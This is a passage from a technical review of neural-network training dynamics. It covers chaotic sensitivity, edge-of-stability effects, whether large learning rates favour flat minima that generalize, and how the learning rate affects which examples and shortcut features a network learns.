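Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also compared runs, using a network closer to those used in practice. They trained a ResNet-20, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. At a chosen time they copied the network, perturbed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both versions on the same random batches. The two runs shared all their randomness, so only the perturbation could make them diverge.

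Their main measure was the loss barrier. They moved in a straight line between the two final sets of weights and recorded how far the training loss rose above the level expected from its values at the two ends. A barrier near zero suggests both networks lie in the same low-loss region, and a high one means they do not.

At the start of training, a perturbation 0.01% the size of the initial weights led to a large barrier, as did changing a single weight. The same perturbations applied 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. By the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial scale had a measurable effect.

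This early change is hard to attribute to a falling learning rate. The learning rate rose for the first 2% of training and then fell, so a copy made at 0.5% still went through the largest steps, yet it was far more likely to end up in the same region as the original than a copy made at the start. Large steps also increase the early sensitivity, since a warm-up ten times longer reduced the barriers. Combining the longer warm-up with a wider, shallower network reduced them further but did not remove them.

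Neither the barriers nor the distance between weights grew exponentially over the whole run, and Kwok and colleagues present this as evidence against a simple dynamical-systems picture. It is evidence against steady exponential separation throughout training, but it is consistent with a short burst of exponential separation early on. At the rates found in the iris and digit networks, such a burst would end within about 60 steps, and slower separation could follow.

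*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that small perturbations early in training led to loss barriers and different functions, while later ones had much less effect. The neural tangent kernel changed a lot during the early, sensitive phase and then became more stable.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on a new task, was usually much less sensitive than training from random weights, but more pre-training did not always reduce the sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pre-training. On two of the tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pre-training could also increase sensitivity when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems.

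### Reconciling the results

Some of the conflict disappears if the fast oscillation is irregular but its average is predictable. With three eigenvalues at the threshold, the central flow predicted the variance of an oscillation that looked erratic, and Farid's weak separation is consistent with this. But a predictable average does not always determine the outcome. On the double well at η = 2, for example, even the exact long-run distribution does not determine which minimum a run reaches once η decreases. The central-flow tests compared a run with its own average path, but did not check whether a slightly perturbed copy would follow the same path.

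A second account is that most of the sensitivity occurs early in training. The ResNet copies are the most direct evidence for this, because they were made at different points in training. The account also explains how Damian and colleagues can predict a run at the edge of stability from quantities measured during the run, even though a tiny change at the start would have led to a different run. However, fine-tuning suggests that sensitivity can increase again when the task changes.

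The weights of nearby runs may also separate while the learned function hardly changes. Networks have many symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function the same. These symmetries allow many attractors to coexist, and *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) cites numerical evidence that the attractors are chaotic. If nearby runs end on attractors that are copies of each other under a symmetry, they make the same predictions with different weights.

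A loss barrier cannot rule this out, because two networks that compute exactly the same function can have a barrier between them. On the two-factor loss, the minima (2, ½) and (½, 2) both multiply the input by 1. Halfway between them, both weights are 1.25 and their product is 1.56, which gives a loss of 0.16.

Kwok and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of a difference. They reordered the neurons of one ResNet to match the other as closely as possible, but this did not lower the barriers. Activations in the last block also differed more after earlier and larger perturbations, and pairs whose activations differed more had higher accuracy when their outputs were averaged. Such a gain requires the two networks to differ on at least some inputs, so this is fairly good evidence that the perturbation changed the function, even though overall accuracy was similar. The copies of the iris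 network at η = 0.01 drifted apart while their loss curves coincided, so they are more likely to differ only in their weights, although equal losses do not guarantee equal predictions.

The evidence best supports strong sensitivity early in training, followed by motion that is at most weakly chaotic around a fairly predictable path. The evidence for the later behavior comes mainly from small full-batch models and the ResNet copies, and there is no comparable measurement for the pre-training of a large language model.

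One experiment could separate the explanations. Train a network with full batches at a fixed η, make slightly perturbed copies at the start and again well after the sharpness has reached 2/η, and average the weights of each run over a window long enough to remove the oscillation. The copies made late would then behave as follows:

| Explanation | Raw weights | Averaged weights | Predictions from averaged weights |
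|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular motion around a predictable average | separate | stay close | agree |
| Sensitivity only early in training | stay close | stay close | agree |
| Separation in the weights alone | separate | separate | agree |
| Lasting sensitivity of the learned function | separate | separate | differ |

None of the studies above makes all these comparisons on the same run. The experiment would also need a control with a much smaller learning rate, run for the same flow time. If the copies made at the start separate just as fast in the control, the early sensitivity comes from the shape of the loss rather than the step size.

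## Whether large steps select solutions that generalize better

The usual argument is that large steps help a network do well on new data because they keep gradient descent away from sharp minima, and flat minima generalize better. The evidence that large steps exclude sharp minima is much stronger than the evidence that flat minima generalize better.

### Which minima a run can settle at

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, asked which of a network's many perfect fits a given algorithm can stay at. For full-batch gradient descent, these are the minima with sharpness at most 2/η. To see how much this matters in practice, they trained two small image networks with squared error on 1,000 examples each and measured the final sharpness:

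| η | 2/η | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverges |

Stability only sets an upper limit on sharpness, so the runs at small η could also have ended at the flat minima in the lower rows. But nearly all of them ended close to their own limit, as expected from progressive sharpening. In these networks, the learning rate therefore largely determines the sharpness of the solution.

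Training on random batches rules out more minima than full-batch gradient descent does. Wu and colleagues define non-uniformity as the standard deviation of the curvature across training examples. At a stable minimum, it can be at most about √B/η when the batch size B is small, where η is the learning rate. Their simplest example has one weight, two training examples, and minima at 0 and 1. At 0, both examples have curvature 2. At 1, one has curvature 0.2 and the other 3.8, so the average is also 2. With η = 0.7, full-batch gradient descent multiplies a small deviation from either minimum by −0.4 each step, so both are stable. With one random example per step, the multiplier at 1 is either 0.86 or −1.66, and the mean squared deviation grows by 75% a step. The run therefore moves to the minimum at 0, where the multiplier is always −0.4.

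The mean square can be too strict a test because a few runs with large deviations can dominate it. If each step multiplies a deviation by 0.1 or −1.6 with equal probability, the mean square grows by more than a quarter per step. Yet almost every run converges, because two steps, one of each kind, shrink the deviation to 0.16 of its original size. According to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), the correct condition is a negative Lyapunov exponent at the minimum, though the proof needs extra assumptions about the minimum.

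Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a limit of 2/η on the sum of all the curvatures (the trace of the Hessian) at the minima that training with random batches tends to select. The limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters or examples. Suppose η is 0.01, so that 2/η is 200, and a minimum has curvature 100 in 1,000 directions. Full-batch gradient descent can stay there because the sharpness of 100 is below 200, but the trace of 100,000 is far above the limit for random batches.

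These conditions restrict the final solution much less with cross-entropy loss, because at any learning rate a sufficiently confident solution is flat enough to be stable. Large steps can then affect the final solution only by changing the path training takes earlier.

### Leaving a sharp minimum

Wu and colleagues also tested whether runs that leave a sharp minimum end up with better accuracy. They trained a network with full batches at η = 0.1 on 1,200 Fashion-MNIST examples, 200 of which had random labels. It reached a minimum with sharpness 19.9, non-uniformity 51.7 and a test accuracy of 71.44%. They then restarted training from there with different settings:

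| Restart | Limit at a stable minimum | Outcome | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1, batches of 100 | non-uniformity 100 | stays | 70.90% |
| η = 0.1, batches of 4 | non-uniformity 20 | leaves | 72.42% |
| η = 0.3, full batch | sharpness 6.7 | leaves | 72.69% |
| η = 0.5, full batch | sharpness 4 | leaves | 72.52% |

The stability conditions correctly predicted which runs would leave the minimum. Those that left gained about one percentage point, and on clean data the gains were between 0.2 and 0.7 points. Starting every run from the same weights makes the comparison fairer, but the gains are small, and leaving the minimum changed other things besides the sharpness. Wu and colleagues also constructed an example where the flatter solution does worse, and concluded that the link to generalization "can go both ways".

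### A task that needs large steps

Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, studied a task where one can see exactly what large steps contribute. Each input is a list of d numbers, all containing random noise. One of them, at a random position, also contains a signal of +λ or −λ, and the sign of the signal is the label. The network has two output weights, a⁻ and a⁺, and a single bias b:

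f(x) = a⁻ Σ ReLU(−xᵢ + b) + a⁺ Σ ReLU(xᵢ + b)

With b = 0, half of the noise values pass through each sum. With b = −1, a unit responds only to values beyond 1, which removes most of the noise but lets a signal of size 3 through. Ahn and colleagues call such a unit a threshold neuron.

They trained this network with d = 200, λ = 3 and 300 examples. Every run covered the same flow time, so larger steps did not mean more training. The bias hardly moved at η = 0.000025 or η = 0.00025. At η = 0.0025 it fell noticeably, while the loss went up and down and a⁻ + a⁺ oscillated wildly. The bias began to fall noticeably near η = 8π/d² ≈ 0.00063. Test accuracy rose with the learning rate.

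The critical value comes from the noise. Summed over all d numbers, the noise contributes roughly A·g(b) to the output, where A = d(a⁻ + a⁺) and g(b) is the average of ReLU(z + b) over standard normal noise z. This contribution is about the same for both labels, so the loss is lowest when it is zero, which means A = 0 with any value of b. In the approximation that Ahn and colleagues use, A has an effective learning rate of 2d²η, and the curvature along A is g(b)²/4, which equals 1/(8π) at b = 0. The usual stability rule then gives

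2d²η · 1/(8π) < 2, or η < 8π/d²

Above this value, A oscillates around zero. As in self-stabilization, the oscillation lowers the curvature, here by lowering the bias b and with it g(b), until A = 0 becomes stable. At η = 0.0025, g(b) has to fall to half its starting value, which requires b to be about −0.49 or lower.

For this approximate model, Ahn and colleagues prove that the final bias is within order 1/d² of zero when η is below the critical value. When η is above it, they prove that the bias ends below zero by an amount that does not shrink as d grows.

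This is the clearest case for a benefit, because the instability changes the function the network computes and it is easy to see why the new function is better. But the benefit depends on the task. A negative bias discards small values, which here are mostly noise. If the labels depended on small values, the same change in b would discard useful information.

### Test accuracy beyond the threshold

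Image networks also tend to generalize better once the learning rate is large enough to cause instability. Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and hundreds of small VGG networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent. Validation accuracy was flat below the stability threshold, rose sharply above it, and fell at very large learning rates. The range of learning rates that improved accuracy spanned nearly a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and was narrower on Fashion-MNIST.

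They then trained larger networks on all of CIFAR-10, with and without a tenfold enlargement of the data by cropping and flipping the images. The validation accuracies, in percent, included:

| η | VGG19, original images | VGG19, enlarged data | ResNet-20, enlarged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.1 | 78.1 | 83.7 |
| 0.4 | 70.5 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| 1.6 | 72.7 | 84.0 | 87.0 |
| 3.2 | 73.6 | 84.1 | 87.3 |

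Wang and Roberts propose that instability flattens the loss by rotating the sharpest directions. In a product of a small weight and a large one, the loss is sharpest along the small weight. The leading eigenvector of the Hessian turns towards that axis below the threshold and away from it above the threshold. They saw similar rotations in the Fashion-MNIST network during bursts of instability. Cutting η to a fifth in the middle of a burst reversed the rotation, and larger learning rates produced more rotation, which is good evidence that instability causes it.

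It is less clear that the rotations cause the flattening. The theorem on flattening concerns a random-walk model in which X, the logarithm of a measure of higher-order curvature, moves up or down with equal probability, in steps that are larger when X is larger. For example, if each step is a tenth of X, going up from 1 and then down gives 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99, and going down and then up gives 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. The median therefore drifts downward although the average stays at 1. This drift follows from the assumption that steps are random and grow with X. Full-batch gradient descent has no such randomness, so the theorem gives a possible reason for flattening but does not prove that networks flatten.

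In other experiments, VGG networks that spent longer at a large learning rate before switching to η = 0.021 ended at flatter minima and had higher test accuracy. Wang and Roberts also compared a learning rate of 0.002 with batch noise at full strength against a rate of 0.013 with the noise scaled down to 0.39 times its size. A common theory that treats training as a random diffusion predicts equal generalization for both, but the larger learning rate did better. They also capped how much Adam shrinks its steps along sharp directions, which brought back some instability and improved validation accuracy.

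One result suggests that flatness is not the whole explanation. Networks trained with large steps on random batches reached about the same final sharpness as networks trained with large steps on full batches, but did better on new images.

### Making a network sharper without changing its function

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known objection to explaining generalization by flatness. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one can multiply all the weights in one layer by a positive α and divide those in the next by α without changing the function.

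Take a network with two hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + √2·ReLU(−√2·x)

It outputs x for positive inputs and 2|x| for negative ones. Suppose the training data are f(1) = 1 and f(−1) = 2, and the loss is the average of half the squared errors. The network fits both examples exactly, and the sharpness is 2. Rescaling the layers gives:

| α | First-layer weights | Second-layer weights | Sharpness | f(3) |
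|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1.414 | 1, 1.414 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 10, −14.14 | 0.1, 0.1414 | 100.01 | 3 |
| 100 | 100, −141.4 | 0.01, 0.01414 | 10,000 | 3 |

All three networks make the same prediction for every input, so they generalize equally well. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian is nonzero at a minimum of a two-layer ReLU network, other minima compute the same function and are arbitrarily sharp. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't distinguish these minima, because the volume is infinite at every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network with nonzero weights in both layers.

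However, gradient descent acts on parameters, so networks that compute the same function can differ in stability. At η = 0.1, the sharpness threshold is 20. The network with α = 1 is stable, but near the rescaled copy with α = 10, each step multiplies a deviation along the sharpest direction by about −9, so training at this learning rate will almost never end there. Finite steps also tend to balance the layers, as in the two-factor loss. Sharpness could therefore be connected to generalization among the solutions that training reaches, even though the connection fails among all possible settings of the weights.

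Rescaling can raise the sharpness of the example without limit, but no choice of α lowers it below 2, so a learning rate above 1 would rule out this function. Low sharpness therefore limits which functions the network can represent, even though one can't infer anything about the function from high sharpness. Dinh and colleagues show that this limit depends on how one writes the network. A common technique called weight normalization stores each weight vector as a length and a separate direction vector of arbitrary size, and the curvature with respect to the direction vector can then be made arbitrarily small.

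The reply saves the idea that large steps select certain solutions, but it does not show that those solutions are better.

### Flat solutions that memorize

Low sharpness does not prevent a network from memorizing its training data. Take 10,000 random inputs of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, each with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1. The inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, and with near certainty every inner product between two of them is below ½. One can therefore give each example xᵢ its own neuron,

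vᵢ·ReLU(s(xᵢ·x − ½))

which is active on that example and no other. Choosing |vᵢ|·s/2 = 1, with the sign of vᵢ equal to the label, fits every label exactly. On almost every new input all the neurons are silent, so the network outputs zero and has learned nothing.

This solution is extremely flat. Each neuron affects only one of the 10,000 terms in the average loss, and with the best choice of s, about 2.4, the sharpness is

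2√2/10,000 ≈ 0.0003

The minimum is stable at any learning rate below about 7,000, so no practical learning rate excludes it.

In one dimension, the same trick fails because a ReLU neuron is active on every input to one side of its threshold. Suppose there are n evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, with label 1 for the middle input and 0 for all the others. To fit these labels, the slope of the function must change by at least 2n near the middle, and the neurons that produce this change are active on about half of the examples. The sharpness is then at least about 0.14n. With 1,000 examples that is 144, so the solution is unstable at any learning rate above about 0.014. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) gives the general positive result for networks with one input variable.

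Tongtong Liang and co-workers (2025) found that generalization guarantees for stable minima of ReLU networks break down as the input dimension grows. They call this failure "neural shattering", in which neurons divide the data into tiny groups. Their later work ties the guarantees to the geometry of the data, and the example above suggests why. A plane can separate any point on a sphere from all the others, so data on a sphere are easy to memorize one example at a time. If the data lie along a straight line in the same 1,000-dimensional space, each neuron again splits them at a single threshold, and memorization requires high sharpness.

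The memorizing network is a stable minimum, but training won't necessarily find it. A guarantee of generalization for high-dimensional data would have to use something besides stability, such as where training starts or how the data are distributed.

### Low sharpness against small weights

Very small steps also bias gradient descent toward certain solutions, and large steps can counteract that bias. In some models, gradient flow from small starting weights finds solutions with a small norm (the total size of the weights). *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) compares networks trained from the same starting weights at many learning rates. Below a critical learning rate, equal to 2 divided by the highest sharpness along gradient flow, the final norm and sharpness hardly changed with the learning rate. Above it, the final sharpness fell in inverse proportion to the learning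 rate, while the norm rose roughly linearly. This happened with fully connected and convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision Transformer.

The best test loss always came from a learning rate above the critical value, so some reduction in sharpness helped. Further reduction raised test loss in some experiments but not others. With squared error on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, test loss fell and then rose again as the learning rate increased. This pattern was weaker on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with cross-entropy and absent on the same images with squared error.

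In a small model from the same paper, reducing sharpness can first help generalization and then hurt it. The prediction is u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, where each coefficient uᵢ is the square of a trained weight. The only training example has inputs 1 and 3 and target 4, so every solution satisfies u₁ + 3u₂ = 4. The squared norm of the weights is u₁ + u₂, and the sharpness is 4(u₁ + 9u₂).

Suppose the correct rule is to add the two inputs, so u₁ = u₂ = 1. If training ends at the solution with the smallest norm that is still stable, one gets:

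| η | 2/η | u₁, u₂ | Squared norm | Expected loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.042 | 48 or more | 0, 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 3.5, 0.17 | 3.67 | 3.47 |
| 0.125 | 16 | 4, 0 | 4 | 5 |

The last column assumes that new inputs are independent and have a standard normal distribution. The solution with the smallest norm uses only the larger input, and the flattest solution uses only the smaller one. The best solution lies between them. If the target depended only on the second input, the smallest learning rates would do best instead. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* describes a case in a simple classification model where the solution with the lowest sharpness has a lower test error than the solution that gradient flow is biased toward, but still misclassifies half of the new examples.

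### Sharpness and accuracy across trained networks

If flatness were a good general explanation, flatter networks would usually do better on new data. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this mainly with Transformers. They trained some networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and fine-tuned pre-trained image and language models. To avoid the rescaling problem, they used adaptive sharpness, which is measured by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size.

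Sharpness correlated poorly with generalization and better with training settings such as the learning rate. Higher learning rates went with better generalization in some setups and worse in others. In several cases, sharper networks consistently made fewer errors on data from a different distribution than the training data.

Sensitivity to rescaling is only one reason why sharpness predicts generalization poorly. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance to rescaling as necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure, while *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats it as desirable but not necessary. Measures that use more of the Hessian's spectrum, like the sharpness dimension, may predict generalization better than the largest eigenvalue does.

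The learning rate can also make sharpness correlate with accuracy even if flatness itself has no effect. Raising η lowers the sharpness and separately changes the training path and the features the network learns. All of these changed together in Wang and Roberts's experiments. Their results are good evidence that learning rates above the threshold improve accuracy on standard image tasks, but much weaker evidence that flatness is the reason.

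Theoretical results are consistent with this. Instability can improve the learned function, as with threshold neurons, but the memorizing network and the two-input model show that flatter solutions can also generalize poorly. Large steps are therefore a source of implicit bias, but whether that bias helps depends on the data and the architecture. Isolating the effect of flatness would require changing the sharpness while keeping the learning rate, batch size and training time fixed, and the change would have to alter the function, not just rescale its layers.

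## Experiments on which examples and features are learned

Two networks with the same average accuracy can get different examples right, or the same ones for different reasons. A network may classify planes correctly because it recognizes their shape or the blue sky usually behind them. The sky is a shortcut (also called a spurious correlation), a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In several experiments, researchers have varied the learning rate and looked at which examples and features the network learned.

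### The order in which a network learns patterns

Networks that start with a large learning rate often do worse at first than those that start with a small one, then overtake them once the rate drops. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, explained this by the order in which a network learns two kinds of pattern. One kind fits a simple rule but is noisy, so learning it well takes many examples. The other varies so little that a network can memorize it from a few examples, but only by using a more complicated rule. In their example, 20% of the data contains only the noisy pattern, 20% only the memorizable one, and 60% both.

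With a small learning rate, the network memorizes the memorizable pattern first. The examples with both patterns then produce almost no gradient, so the network learns the noisy pattern from only the remaining 20% of the data. With a large learning rate, noise in the updates keeps disturbing the precise weights that the memorizable pattern requires. The network therefore learns the noisy pattern first, from 80% of the examples, and learns the memorizable pattern after the learning rate drops. Li and colleagues proved this for a two-layer network.

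They also stamped a memorizable 7 × 7 pixel patch on most CIFAR-10 images and replaced some images with the patch alone. With a small learning rate, a network learned the patch quickly and reached 70% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 83% after training on the full data without patches. With a large learning rate, the network did not learn the patch until they lowered the rate.

This explanation relies on noise rather than instability. The proof adds random noise to every gradient, and noise can partly replace large steps in practice. Injecting noise into a network trained with a small learning rate raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 by 4.7 percentage points. Full-batch training has no such noise, so any effect of the learning rate there needs another explanation.

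### Opposing signals

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full batches and picked out the images whose loss changed most at each step. These images came in pairs of groups that share a strong feature but need opposite responses to it. For example, planes and birds both appear against blue sky. A step that strengthens the link from sky to "plane" lowers the loss on planes and raises it on birds, and the next step does the reverse.

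They use a two-layer linear network to show how such a feature can make the loss sharper. The output is c(b·x + b₀·x₀), where x is the useful input and x₀ is a strong feature that appears in a few examples with either sign. The best value of b₀ is zero, but the curvature along b₀ is c²A, where A is the mean of x₀² over the data. The network has to increase c to fit the useful input. If c² grows from 1 to 9, the curvature along b₀ grows ninefold, although the network has stopped using x₀. This is one possible source of progressive sharpening.

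The proof only covers training up to the stability threshold, so the evidence for what happens afterwards is experimental. When Rosenfeld and Risteski fed a plain sky-coloured image to the ResNet during training, its internal response first grew. The predictions then began to swing between "plane" and other classes, and the response slowly shrank. In a VGG network, they compared ordinary gradient descent with a run whose learning rate was small enough to approximate gradient flow. The runs were similar up to the edge of stability, but afterwards the response to opposing signals decayed under ordinary gradient descent and kept growing in the run with the small learning rate.

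They suggest that the losing group drives this decay. When the network relies too much on sky, the loss and gradient of the birds grow while those of the planes shrink, so the next updates mostly go toward fitting the birds. The comparison of learning rates supports the claim that oscillation weakens the feature. But the images were sorted into groups by eye, and a weaker response to sky does not necessarily mean better accuracy on birds.

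### How oscillation can strengthen a weak feature

Oscillation can also help a network learn weak features. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2023) studies data with a weak feature in every example and a strong one in only some. Lu, Wu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained with small steps learns mainly the strong feature and fails on new examples that lack it. With large, oscillating steps, the network also learns the weak feature.

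A version with one neuron and one training example is enough to see why. Let p and q be the neuron's responses to the strong and the weak feature, p² + q² its output, and 1 the target. One step gives

p → (1 + ar)p and q → (1 + br)q, with r = 1 − p² − q²

Here a and b are proportional to the learning rate and to the squared lengths of the strong and weak features respectively, so b is smaller than a. If the weak feature is half as long as the strong one, b is a/4. With tiny steps, when p grows by some factor, q grows by only the fourth root of that factor. By the time p has grown a hundredfold, q has roughly tripled, and learning stops because the output has reached 1.

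While q is negligible, p follows the double-well map with a in place of η. Just above a = 1 it settles into a two-cycle, with errors r₁ and r₂ of opposite sign. Since p returns to its old value after two steps, (1 + ar₁)(1 + ar₂) = 1. Using this to eliminate r₁ + r₂, the growth of q over the same two steps is

(1 + br₁)(1 + br₂) = 1 + b(a − b)|r₁r₂|

This is above 1 whenever b is smaller than a, so the weak feature grows in every cycle. At a = 1.1 and b = 0.275 it grows by 1.9% per cycle and doubles in about 75 steps. The run can settle only once ap² + bq² is below 1, which requires q² to exceed 0.12. The weak feature then supplies at least 12% of the output.

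The algebra doesn't depend on whether the weak feature is useful. With one training example, a meaningless detail of that example would grow in the same way. Lu and colleagues get a favourable result because, in their data, the weak feature recurs in every example and always indicates the correct label.

### Splitting a run at the threshold

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how the edge of stability affects different examples, in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, using full batches, squared error and η = 0.01. When the sharpness first reached the stability threshold, 2/η = 200, they split the run into two branches. One branch kept η, and the other halved it, which raised its threshold to 400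 and took it off the edge.

They followed 200 of the training examples, in four groups of 50. The last column below gives the squared cosine between a group's gradient and the sharpest direction, as a median over the period soon after sharpness reached the threshold:

| Group | How the researchers chose or made it | Branch with lower loss | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | close to the average image of its class | halved η | 0.02 |
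| Borderline | similar images belong to both classes about equally | halved η | 0.09 |
| Atypical | typical image pushed far away from the other class | same η | 0.68 |
| Mislabelled | typical image with the wrong label | same η | 0.47 |

These results are medians over five random starting points. The branches are identical up to the split, so the later differences come from the learning rate. Kwag and colleagues compare the branches at equal flow time, when the branch with halved η has taken twice as many steps since the split. Typical images therefore fall behind at the edge for the same flow time, but not necessarily for the same computation.

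### Which groups gain

Self-stabilization predicts which groups should gain. At the edge, the average path of a run follows −∇L − (α/β)∇S instead of −∇L, where S is the sharpness, α the rate at which descent would raise it, and β = ‖∇S‖². Let ℓₖ be the average loss of group k. Just after the split, it changes per unit of flow time at the rate

−∇ℓₖ·∇L off the edge

−∇ℓₖ·∇L − (α/β)∇ℓₖ·∇S at the edge

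The difference is (α/β)Qₖ, where Qₖ = ∇ℓₖ·∇S. Kwag and colleagues call Qₖ the selector. A group gains from staying at the edge if Qₖ is positive, meaning that reducing the sharpness also reduces the group's loss.

Suppose that sharpness rises with one coordinate z. A tenth of the examples have a loss gradient of 2 along z, and the rest have a gradient of −1. The overall gradient is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so ordinary descent raises z at a rate of 0.7. This lowers the loss on each majority example at a rate of 0.7 and raises the loss on each minority example at a rate of 1.4. At the edge of stability, z stops rising, so the majority's loss stops falling and the minority's stops rising.

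The average of ∇ℓₖ over the whole training set is ∇L, so the average selector is −α, which is negative as long as descent increases the sharpness. Staying at the edge therefore makes the total loss fall more slowly per unit of flow time, and any group of examples whose loss falls faster there is an exception.

Computing ∇S requires third derivatives, so Kwag and colleagues mostly tracked a simpler quantity, the squared projection of the group's gradient on the sharpest direction. When they did compute the selector, its ranking of groups and checkpoints was similar to that of the corresponding alignment measure (rank correlation 0.81). But the projection is never negative, so it can't be used by itself to determine whether a group gains or loses.

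### Two controls

A group of images must pull the weights in a common direction to gain at the edge of stability, and distance from the class average is not enough. Kwag and colleagues tested this by pushing the atypical images equally far, but each in its own random direction instead of a shared one. The squared projection fell about tenfold and the advantage largely disappeared. Gradients that point in random directions mostly cancel, so the average of 50 of them is much smaller than if they all pointed the same way.

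The second control replaced squared error with cross-entropy. The gradient from an example is then roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the network's probability for the assigned label. This factor is 0.01 for a correctly labelled image with p = 0.99 and 0.99 for a mislabelled one with p = 0.01. The atypical images stayed aligned with the sharpest direction, but their gradients shrank, and only the mislabelled images still gained. This control isolates the effect less well than the first because changing the loss also changes the rest of training, but it is more relevant to practice because most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy.

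The atypical images were artificial, so Kwag and colleagues also looked at all 10,000 unmodified training examples. Before the edge, an image's distance from its class average was almost unrelated to how well its gradient aligned with the sharpest direction (rank correlation −0.11). The correlation rose to 0.39 at the edge and became negative later in training. This shows that the gradients of naturally unusual images also tend to align with the sharpest direction for a while, but it doesn't show that the network learns these images faster.

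With cats and dogs instead of cars and trucks, the borderline images were the furthest from their class averages, and they gained most. Pushing the atypical images further out made those images gain most again. Accuracy on slightly altered borderline test images, a measure of robustness to attack, was higher at the edge before this change and lower after it. Loss on new images far outside the training distribution was lower at the edge only after the change. These test results don't support a general claim that the edge makes networks more robust, because each comes from a single random seed and they reverse when the data change.

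The split had similar effects with momentum and with random batches of 128. In a small ResNet, the mislabelled images gained most. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet with two or three classes, only the atypical images gained. With five or ten classes, every group did better off the edge. Kwag and colleagues suggest that several sharp directions compete when there are more classes, so no single group dominates.

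### Shortcuts in image networks

Evidence from larger networks comes from Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Most of their datasets pair a feature that determines the label with a simpler one that usually agrees with it in training. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour matches the digit in 97.5% of the training images. They then measured accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer helps. Most networks trained on small random batches at a constant learning rate until they fitted every training example. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy, in percent, over the learning rates tried:

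| Dataset | Label depends on | Shortcut | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit shape | colour | fully connected | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Colored MNIST | digit shape | colour | ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Double MNIST | dim digit | bright digit | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | object | digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of corruption | ResNet-18 | 35.2 | 47.8 |
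| CelebA | gender | hair colour | Swin Transformer | 40.9 | 48.2 |

The CelebA row gives accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training began to fail. The effect was often large, but in a fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, the learning rate changed accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Networks trained at large rates also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers deleted neurons, which is the "compressibility" in the title.

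Other settings can reach similar accuracy. These are the best results for a ResNet-18 when Barsbey and colleagues varied one setting at a time:

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2 | 47.5 | 96.4 |
| Batch size | 90.3 | 46.2 | 96.6 |
| Momentum | 91.2 | 46.4 | 95.7 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 89.7 | 47.1 | 97.1 |
| Extra weight on hard examples | 91.8 | 40.4 | 95.9 |
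| Explicit search for flat minima | 91.0 | 34.1 | 95.8 |
| Large learning rate and penalty | 94.3 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The learning rate is at or near the top in each column, but its lead is often a point or less. Momentum is not really a separate alternative, since raising it also increases how far each gradient eventually moves the weights. The search for flat minima did much worse on MNIST-CIFAR, which suggests that flatness alone does not explain the benefit of large steps.

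Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit to the network's confidence. Early in training, the network relies on the shortcut and misclassifies the images that contradict it. Large steps quickly increase the size of the network's output scores, which makes it more confident in these mistakes, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

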